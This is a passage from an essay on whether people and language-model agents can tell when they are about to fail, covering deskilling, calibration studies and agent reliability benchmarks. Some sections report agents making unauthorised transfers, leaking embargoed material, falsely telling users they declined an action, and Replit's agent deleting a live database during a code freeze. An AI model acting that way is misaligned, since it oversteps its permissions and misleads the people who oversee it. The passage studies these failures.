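Kahneman and Klein also observed that people know the limits of their expertise better in occupations with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Engineers and weather forecasters, for example, tend to refuse questions outside their field. This is close to the second premise, but on their account the ability depends on the job as well as the person.

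Rare emergencies seem to fail the second condition. A short-haul pilot who makes 500 flights a year for 30 years will make 15,000 flights. At the rates in the NASA articles, this pilot will deal with about 3,000 malfunctions but has only about a 2% chance of being in an accident. The pilot gets plenty of practice at noticing small problems, usually with quick feedback, and almost none at noticing the beginning of a disaster.

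This matters less when an emergency has familiar parts. Nobody had experience with an A380 with 650 damaged wires, but the Qantas pilots knew how a healthy aircraft responds to its controls. They tested the controls in each configuration, which let them handle the emergency as a series of familiar situations with immediate feedback. The Air France copilots had no similar experience, because they had never had in-flight training in manual handling at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there.

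Simulators can supply some of the missing experience. A pilot can practise an engine fire every six months and find out within minutes whether they responded correctly. For emergencies that nobody has thought of, training can at most give people experience with many partly similar problems and the habit of checking their assumptions.

### How automation takes away practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when designers automate work in stages, they automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator with the ones they couldn't work out how to automate. So the operator, whom the designers often consider unreliable, ends up with the hardest part of the job. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

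Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* explains why people are badly placed to monitor an automatic system and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a machine may no longer be able to run it well. Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong, which is when the task needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator misses the early signs and sees the fault only when the controller can no longer compensate.

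She added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors would not have. The automatic systems that least often need human help may therefore require the most spending on operator training.

This can leave pilots with little practice in flying by hand, as it probably did for the copilot who was flying Air France 447. In the previous six months he had flown 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for ten minutes during each take-off and landing, he did so for less than six hours in total, under 2% of his flying time, and nearly all of it at low altitude. After the accident the BEA recommended that European regulators require regular exercises in manual flying, including recovery from a stall at high altitude.

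There is now some evidence of a similar effect with AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using software to highlight possible growths in the bowel during an examination. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

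This was not a randomised trial, so the two groups of patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill learned over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to flag things, in which case they might recover quickly.

People can also miss errors while the AI is in use. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, and each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, against 85% for those who received correct advice.

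A good model makes far fewer errors than this, which may make each one harder to catch. A pharmacist who checks 50 prescriptions a day from a model that gets one in 1,000 wrong will receive an incorrect one about once every 20 working days. If the pharmacist misses it, the patient may recover anyway and nobody will find out. The pharmacist therefore has few chances to learn what the model's errors look like and often gets no feedback, so Kahneman and Klein's second condition is almost completely unmet.

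### Which people, and in which settings

The evidence supports the second premise only in a narrower form. Trained people can often sense trouble in work they do regularly, if mistakes show up quickly and there is time to stop and check. They are worse at noticing that they are the cause, and worse still at noticing a slow decline in their own abilities. Nobody has measured how often pilots or surgeons stop in time, compared with how often they carry on into a serious error, across a representative sample of close calls.

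This evidence weakens the third premise. General intelligence probably helped de Crespigny, but it didn't stop doctors from misjudging their own competence. Differences in practice, feedback and available time explain more of the contrast between his flight and Air France 447 than general intelligence does. General intelligence could still be what lets people benefit from practice in so many kinds of task, and studies that compare only humans can't rule that out.

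The result also changes which operator a language model should be compared with. A rested, well-practised operator with time to think is a demanding standard, and few models have been fairly compared with one. But if an employer gives the routine work to a model and keeps a person on hand for emergencies, that person will not stay well practised for long. It is then fairer to compare the model with the same person after several years of mostly watching a screen.

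## Whether language models can tell when they are about to fail

Researchers seldom give people and language models the same test of self-assessment. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) did so with 405 questions about the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, too late for the models to have learned the results in training, and the researchers turned off web search so the models couldn't look them up.

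The study tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a group of scientists who answered questions close to their specialities. About three-quarters of the scientists had doctorates. Each question described an experiment, and the scientists and models predicted its outcome by choosing an option, giving a number or writing a short explanation. They also rated, from one to five, how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment.

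The experts got about 20% of their predictions right and the models between 14% and 26%, but the experts knew which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to help decide which experiments to skip.

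When the researchers sorted the questions by how predictable experts had rated them, the models also did better on the more predictable ones. The questions therefore contained signs of how hard they would be, but the models' own ratings didn't reflect them. Models also seemed unable to tell what they needed to know. Background notes written by experts raised their accuracy by about three points, but most models did worse after writing notes of their own.

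The experts' 80% probably rests on few answers. Suppose a share x of their answers had the highest rating, and the rest were right at least 5% of the time. An overall accuracy of 20% then requires

80x + 5(1 − x) ≤ 20, so x ≤ 0.2.

At most a fifth of the answers can have had the top rating, which is about 80 if each question got one answer. The percentages given for the experts' degrees, fields and countries all fit a total of 39 people, so the group was also small. Predicting an experiment differs from running a plant, where warnings often come during the work. Developers have since replaced the leading models in the test, so it can't show how current ones compare.

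The result can differ on other material. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) cites a study by Trent Cash and colleagues in which people and models answered trivia questions and interpreted hand-drawn pictures. The models were usually at least as good as the people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The scientists in SciPredict had experience in their own fields, where experiments could correct them, which is close to what Kahneman and Klein require before they trust a hunch. So models may be worse than practised specialists at judging their limits, but no worse than people in general.

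### Agents judging their own work

An operator has to judge its chances of succeeding at a particular job, often again halfway through. This takes discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to successes than to failures. Researchers usually score it as the share of success–failure pairs in which the success got the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Random confidence scores 50% and a perfect score is 100%.

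Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families to estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than random guessing at telling apart the tasks they would solve and those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, though successive Claude models did improve.

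The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for solving the task and lost $1 for failing. Each task had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve, so a model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that perfectly predicted its own success would average 50 cents per contract. The model could see the results of its earlier contracts.

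Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet 3.5 had become choosier but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. For example, a model that accepts half its contracts and solves 65% of those earns an average of 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per offer.

The models badly underestimated p, the chance of failure in the rule for when to stop, but their decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. That is partly reassuring, because a supervisor who knows how overconfident a model is can adjust its estimates. Experience alone didn't correct them. After failing at half the tasks, every model still predicted that it would succeed at more than half.

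Working on a task didn't reliably improve the models' predictions either. Barkan and colleagues had ten models repair real software in up to 70 steps and asked them after each step to estimate their chance of success again. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the repairs that would succeed, but it also rose slowly on the ones that would fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than at the start.

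Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repairs and had a separate copy of each model estimate the chance that the work would succeed. Both before the work began and after it was finished, the average estimates were far too high:

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after reviewing it | Estimate after looking for bugs |
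|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models scored slightly lower on discrimination after seeing the finished repair than before the work began, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. Seeing a plausible repair may raise a model's confidence. In one case, the copy that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The copy that had seen the finished code estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

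Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates equally for good and bad repairs, which a supervisor could do by subtracting a fixed amount. The other two models lowered their estimates more for repairs that had failed, so looking for bugs may have helped them distinguish bad repairs from good ones, but again the sample was small.

A model's low confidence can be as poor a guide to whether it will fail as its high confidence. Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate its chance of success as it worked, and its confidence fell in 97% of runs. Three-quarters of the way through, its estimates averaged 17%, well below the actual success rate. But its confidence fell slightly more in the runs that went on to succeed. An agent that stopped whenever it had such doubts would abandon runs that would have succeeded at least as often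 as runs that would have failed.

A second opinion from another developer's model may not solve the problem. Before the work began, all three models, each from a different company, predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. This is the common-cause failure that Bloomfield and Rushby warn about.

### The moment of the mistake

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) looked for a drop in confidence at the exact step where a model went wrong. Four small open models worked through mathematics problems and stated their confidence after every step. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first wrong step in each of 2,017 flawed solutions.

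At that step the models' average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more in about 9% of cases for one model and in fewer than 2% for the others. After allowing for how far into the solution a step came, the models' discrimination scores were between 50% and 56%, barely better than chance.

Theron next changed the stated confidence at the wrong step and let the model carry on. Phi-4 reached the right answer 2% of the time when the figure was 95%, and 24.5% of the time when it was 10%. The other models improved by four to ten points. The models could sometimes correct a mistake when the stated confidence was low, but they rarely gave a low figure on their own.

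A monitor could raise it for them, but false alarms have a cost. A low figure placed after a wrong step increased Llama 3.1's success by 10.2 points, while the same figure after a correct step reduced it by 13.0 points. If a share q of the monitor's alarms are genuine, they help on balance only when

10.2q > 13.0(1 − q), or q > 56%.

These models date from 2024. Newer ones, trained to reason at length, often recheck their steps and may catch more of their own mistakes.

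### Self-knowledge or apparent difficulty

Even a good discrimination score doesn't show that a model knows anything about itself, because the model's confidence may reflect how hard a task looks rather than what that model can do. A student could similarly predict many of a classmate's exam results by noticing which questions look hard.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate the two. They asked 20 models whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They then looked at the problems where one model said yes and another said no. If confidence reflects self-knowledge, the model that said yes should do better on those problems.

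The relationship was very weak, averaging 0.037 for general-knowledge questions and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On most benchmarks it disappeared among models of similar overall ability. A model's confidence was about as informative about another model's results as about its own.

The other models' judgments were often more informative than the model's own. Moran and Whiting asked Claude 3 Haiku 20 times per general-knowledge question whether it could answer, and the share of yes answers scored 62% at predicting its success. The average judgment of all the models scored 75%.

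On one mathematics benchmark that seemed to be an exception, the researchers found that models trained to reason were often solving the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. That might not matter to an employer, since the Qantas crew also learned what their aircraft could do by trying the controls. But an operator can only find out this way when the attempt is harmless, so the method works for a mathematics problem but not for a surgical incision.

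*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) reports more favourable results. Cacioli asked 33 models to answer 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their discrimination scores ranged from 50% for the tiny Gemma 3 1B to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. On average, scores were highest on applied and professional questions and lowest on formal reasoning and natural science, the area SciPredict covers.

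Cacioli also examined why some newer models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.1 had answered 80 questions wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Its successor, Opus 4.5, got 35% of them right and was on average eight points less confident about the ones it still got wrong, so it was better at doubting its mistakes. Google's Gemma 4 31B also scored much higher than Gemma 3 27B, but mostly because it correctly answered 83% of the questions that the earlier model had confidently got wrong. It was almost as confident as the earlier model about the rest. A model can therefore get a higher discrimination score by knowing more, without becoming much better at doubting the errors it still makes.

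The results also depend heavily on how the models are asked. Twenty of Cacioli's models had taken another test in which they could keep or withdraw each answer, and their scores on one test didn't predict their scores on the other at all. So Moran and Whiting's yes-or-no questions may have missed self-knowledge that a numerical scale would detect. Cacioli's scores aren't conclusive either, because a model could earn a high one just by recognising hard questions.

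Researchers disagree about what counts as metacognition in language models. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), lists definitions that range from revising a draft answer to judging one's own competence from internal signals. It cites studies both for and against models having the ability.

For critical work, the difference matters most when a task looks easy. A model that relies on its sense of difficulty can flag an obscure drug interaction, but not a routine-looking dose that it in particular tends to get wrong. If other models share that sense of difficulty, they won't flag the dose either.

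### How far training carries over

Models may assess themselves poorly because developers have rarely trained them to do it. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten small open models were trained to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Before training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04. Afterwards it was 0.73 on topics the researchers had left out of the training.

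The comparison makes the training look somewhat more effective than it was, because the untrained models had to write down a number, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence directly from their internal activity. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so a developer would have to run a trained copy alongside an ordinary one to gauge confidence.

Yax and colleagues then investigated what the gauge was measuring. On questions close to the training data, it mostly followed the model's accuracy. On more distant questions it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. Consistency is one minus the entropy of the model's answer probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are), scaled so that 0 means all answers are equally likely and 1 means the model always gives the same one. These made-up examples, each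 with four options, show why the difference matters:

| The model's state | Probability of the right answer | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 97% | 0.88 |
| Has no idea | 25% | 0 |
| Firmly believes a wrong answer | 1% | 0.88 |

A gauge that follows consistency gives a warning in the second case but not in the third.

Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy closely on a new category of arithmetic, but their confidence followed consistency when the questions were about medicine or general science. Even within medicine, training on some topics didn't fully carry over to others. On medical topics left out of its training, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. That confidence is useful on average, but it never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, even on questions where the model reliably chose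 the same wrong answer.

These results are compatible with Moran and Whiting's. Consistency is specific to each model, so models have some information about their own state, but they don't seem to use it much when simply asked whether they can solve a problem. Yax and colleagues tested only small models on factual questions answered without reasoning, and larger models may learn something that generalizes better.

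People may have the same limitation. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Caziot and Mamassian, which found that people's confidence in what they perceived also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The physician who spread typhoid is an extreme example, since he couldn't have discovered his error by introspection alone. But people in critical work often have colleagues or instruments that can contradict them, which a model answering alone doesn't have.

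### Guessing as a product of training

A model that can tell when it doesn't know something may still guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, reported the first of these rates in November, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave the other three in October:

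| Model | Share of unknown answers it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. This roughly fifteenfold difference between leading models released within weeks of each other suggests that language models aren't inherently unable to hold back from guessing. Greater general ability doesn't explain the difference, since Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's overall index but guessed more often.

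The likeliest explanation is what developers reward. Moran and Whiting point out that when training gives a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a model that admits uncertainty never earns anything, while a guess sometimes does. Suppose that a wrong answer costs k points instead, and that declining still earns zero. A model with probability p of being right gains from answering only if

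p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k).

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of nine points, only when it is more than 90% sure. Developers could set a higher penalty for models that will do dangerous work, much as the rule for stopping depends on how much harm an accident would do.

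Liu and colleagues' findings on agents also suggest that developers' choices matter. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better than older ones at declining tasks they should decline, by 13 and 22 points respectively. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at declining them.

A low guessing rate isn't enough to make a model trustworthy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate also doesn't show how many correct answers a cautious model withholds. If training a model not to guess transfers as unevenly as the training Yax and colleagues studied, a model that has learned not to invent dates of birth could still be overconfident about an unusual pressure reading.

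### Seeing a risk and acting anyway

An agent can fail to notice a danger, or it can notice the danger and carry on. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) is about the second kind of failure. The two can look the same in an accident report, but better self-assessment would fix only the first.

In some of Liu and colleagues' test tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work, for instance when a tool broke down or two records disagreed. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received the warning sign from a tool and went ahead anyway. In the rest, the agent never got far enough to receive it.

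The 74% includes an unknown number of agents that received a warning but missed its significance. Others clearly understood it. GPT-5.4 repeated a label that said "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected material. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for verifying a payment was missing, then made unauthorised transfers of $500. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

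In Barkan and colleagues' contracts, by contrast, the models' choices followed their estimates fairly well. The models were asked directly to accept or decline contracts that stated the cost of failure in dollars. Liu and colleagues' agents had to recognize for themselves, partway through a job they had been told to finish, that they had a decision to make. That may partly explain the different results, and Liu and colleagues' setup is closer to how an operator works.

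People also continue despite warnings. The surgeon who left a swab in a baby's chest had heard the nurse's count, and the Air France copilots had a stall warning for 54 seconds. But in both cases someone else was there who could object. An agent working alone lacks that check and may also misreport what it did. In 115 runs, about 3% of those in which the agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user it had declined. A supervisor who relied on its reports would think the safeguard had worked.

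A guard can often stop an agent that recognises a risk and acts anyway, for instance by refusing every transfer that lacks verification. It helps much less when someone first has to notice that a disagreement between two records matters.

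## Whether others can anticipate where a language model will fail

An employer who knows that a driver sees badly at night can assign that driver to day shifts, even if the driver denies having a problem. Engineers could similarly avoid giving a language model tasks it fails at, as long as it failed at roughly the same tasks each time and the engineers could recognise those tasks in advance.

### Five runs of every task

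Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested the first condition on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they used the remaining 26.

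Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also gave it five reworded versions of each instruction, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. In other runs, they changed the format of dates and field names, or interfered with a fifth of the agent's tool calls, such as by making them time out.

The study scored the agents on four dimensions that recur in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, using similar steps and resources. Robustness is how much of its accuracy it keeps when instructions are reworded, data formats change or tools fail. Predictability combines calibration, which is how closely the agent's confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong.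 Safety depends on how often the agent breaks rules, such as a requirement to verify a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

If an agent completes a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency score on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs scores 0.36. Three successes in five runs score 0.04, and five in five score 1. Zero in five also scores 1, because an agent that always fails is as predictable as one that always succeeds.

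Testing an agent with only five runs tends to overstate its score. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each run has a 33% chance of getting a perfect score. Its average score over many such tests would be 0.36 + (4 × 0.8 × 0.2) / 5, or about 0.49, compared with 0.36 if the number of runs were unlimited. The formula also barely distinguishes between agents at the low failure rates that critical work demands. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs scores 0.996 and one that fails once in a million scores 0.999996, although only the second might be fit to run a reactor.

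### Much more accurate, slightly more reliable

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over both sets of tasks. The least and most accurate of the 15 agents compare as follows:

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Same result on repeated runs | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
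| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 67% | 99% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They left out safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on airline customer-service tasks and hardly any on the GAIA benchmark, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

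Calibration improved most clearly. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones, so a model's confidence is still a poor guide to which tasks it will fail.

On the consistency score, an agent loses either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point for each task with mixed results, depending on how the five runs split. The most accurate agent averaged 0.85, so between 16% and 23% of its tasks succeeded on some runs and failed on others. On the rest, it got the same result every time. This is close to what Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. Schneier and Sanders's description of mistakes as scattered seems to fit only a minority of tasks.

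That is fairly good news for the first condition, but it covers only the agents' results, not their methods. The agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but performed them in different orders, so an inspector who approved one run couldn't assume the next would follow the same procedure. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a problem in more ways.

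Agents coped better with broken tools than with reworded instructions. Most recovered from timeouts and error messages, but several lost accuracy on GAIA when the researchers rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. The airline desk offers few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little damage there. On GAIA, it can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake. An employer could reduce this risk by requiring staff to use standard phrases, as air traffic controllers do, but this would help only with instructions that had been standardised.

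The newest models also broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and serious violations were rare. However, GPT-4o judged what counted as a violation, and it can make mistakes.

Other limits of the study matter more. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task shifts an agent's accuracy on them by almost four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues used one software set-up for each set of tasks, and another might have given different results. Where they could, they turned off the random sampling that makes a model's answers vary, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. They also had to stop agents from finding the GAIA answers, some of which were in a file the agents could open or on public websites.

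Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easily people can build safeguards around them. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be perfectly reliable, which might suggest that developers should simply make agents more accurate, but they note that no agent is close to perfect.

### The same mistake or a different one

Suppose a hospital repeatedly asks two models for a dose, and the correct answer is 10 mg. Model A always answers 14 mg, and model B answers 6 mg half the time and 14 mg the other half. Both are always wrong by 4 mg, so both have an average squared error of 16. But A makes the same mistake every time, while B's answers average out to the correct dose.

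Statisticians separate these with the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between individual answers and their own average. A's error is all bias (4² = 16) and B's is all variance. A third model that alternates between 10 mg and 18 mg averages 14 mg. Its bias² and variance are both 16, so its total error is 32.

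The two parts call for different safeguards. A pharmacist who tests A once on this drug will learn of its mistake and can block it from then on. Asking A again won't reveal anything new, because it will give the same answer. B will probably contradict itself if asked several times, which exposes the problem, but nobody can predict which answer it will give next.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the share of models' error that is variance, which they call error-incoherence. This share is 0 for model A, 1 for model B and 0.5 for a third model. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety.

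Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, they compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but more of their error came from variance.

Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, the share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the right target sooner than they learned to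 move towards it consistently.

Averaging E answers divides the variance by E but leaves the bias unchanged. For example, if bias² is 4 and variance is 12, the error is 16, and averaging 12 answers reduces it to 4 + 1 = 5. This works for questions but rarely for actions such as a surgical incision, which can't be made several times and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues expect that when very capable models fail at long, complex tasks, the results will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested only tasks with a definite target and didn't establish why variance grows. They also warn that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal.

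### What critics made of it

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM argued that the paper, from an Anthropic fellowship programme, uses "incoherence" misleadingly. The paper measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A very capable model would therefore count as highly incoherent if its tiny error was almost all variance, and a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, it fell on four of the five groups of questions.

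In replies below the post, members of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of their writing, especially a blog post, had overstated the implications, but they defended the paper's main results. They said that the effect of model size is complex and that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent, but that the effect of task length is extremely robust.

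*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* also challenges the task-length result. A long argument can make a case for any option in a multiple-choice question, while a short one may support only one or two. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model answered, because of the question format. This is a fair objection to a claim about what causes the variance, but it matters less to an engineer, who mainly wants to know whether long jobs produce less predictable mistakes. They apparently do, at least in these models, all of which now have successors.

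RobertM's first objection also matters in practice, because a hospital can't tell from the share of variance how often a model is wrong. If model B erred once in a million doses and model A once in a hundred, B would be far safer, even though its errors would be impossible to predict.

### Mistakes that models share

Bias-type errors are useful to engineers only if someone can work out where they occur. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives some unusually clear examples. Four native speakers wrote 578 test items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam whose meaning depends on context or custom. When a Punjabi parent talks of bathing in the Ganges once a daughter is married, they are expressing relief at fulfilling a duty. All five models tested took it as a travel plan. All five also mistook an elder's remark that a young relative looks thin for mockery, when it is a conventional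 way of showing concern.

The models consistently made these errors by taking the words too literally. The native speakers evidently expected this, because they deliberately included the literal meaning as a wrong answer in the multiple-choice questions. People who know a subject well can therefore anticipate some of a model's failures in it. An engineer who speaks no Punjabi probably couldn't, and neither could a second model that shares the misunderstanding. The five models were open models with at most 111 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may do better on these phrases.

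Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. If so, a hospital that learns where one model fails has also learned something about where its replacement may fail. But this similarity also makes common-cause failures more likely when one model checks another.

### Warning signs before the answer

Engineers who can't predict which tasks a model will fail may still be able to notice a failure while the model is working. Before writing each word or part of a word, a model assigns a probability to every option. If the top two probabilities are close, such as 48% and 47%, that is a sign of uncertainty. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, used such signs to predict which answers would be wrong. They gave a simple statistical classifier the signs from the opening of the model's written reasoning, then from longer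 and longer portions, and finally from all of it.

They found two patterns. In what they call committed failure, the model settled early on a wrong approach and the rest of its reasoning added mostly noise, so the classifier did best with only the early part. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settled on an approach, and the classifier did best with the full text. Their predictions about these patterns held in 20 of the 23 combinations of model and test they analysed.

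A supervisor can use this distinction to judge when a second attempt is worthwhile. A model that never settles tends to give different answers on different attempts, so a majority vote exposes the problem. A model that commits early can give the same wrong answer each time, and the vote then makes that answer look more certain. These patterns roughly correspond to variance and bias, although Thoria and colleagues don't use those terms.

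The method is a long way from use in critical systems. It needs a model that fails fairly often, and the researchers excluded cases where failure rates were outside 15% to 60% and the signals were weak. They also usually excluded cases with fewer than about ten failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 tasks, engineers would need about 100,000 runs to collect ten failures. Some developers don't reveal the probabilities, which is why the study includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but no Claude model.

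### Failures that nobody reports

Most organisations will learn about a model's mistakes from the people who use it. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined how well this works by having Claude Opus 4.6 classify 100,000 English conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Claude identified a failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Only 12% were clearly visible from the user's reaction, and the other 9% were mixed.

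The failures followed patterns. Potts and Sudhof sorted them into eight types, including one for cases they couldn't explain, which held only ten conversations. Three types were by far the most common: the user left abruptly, the model answered a different question from the one the user had in mind, or the model gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. When they put 2,000 of the old questions to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the mix of types hardly changed.

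The 79% overstates how often people miss failures. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. The newer models' answers never reached the original users, so the second test can't show whether people notice more today. The types are also too broad for an engineer to predict which question will go wrong, and an abrupt departure describes the user's behaviour more than the model's mistake.

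Even if users notice half of all failures, that half isn't representative. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and see it break. A company that relied on complaints would learn a lot about its model's programming errors but little about its errors in subjects that users can't check, and it could miss even a perfectly regular pattern of errors in those subjects.

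The remedy is to have specialists check a random sample of the model's work, whether or not anyone has complained. This is slow for rare patterns. By the rule of three, the specialists have to check about 3,000 cases to be fairly sure of seeing a pattern that affects one in 1,000.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on all code changes. The agent also had instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that on the ninth day Lemkin discovered the agent had deleted the live database.

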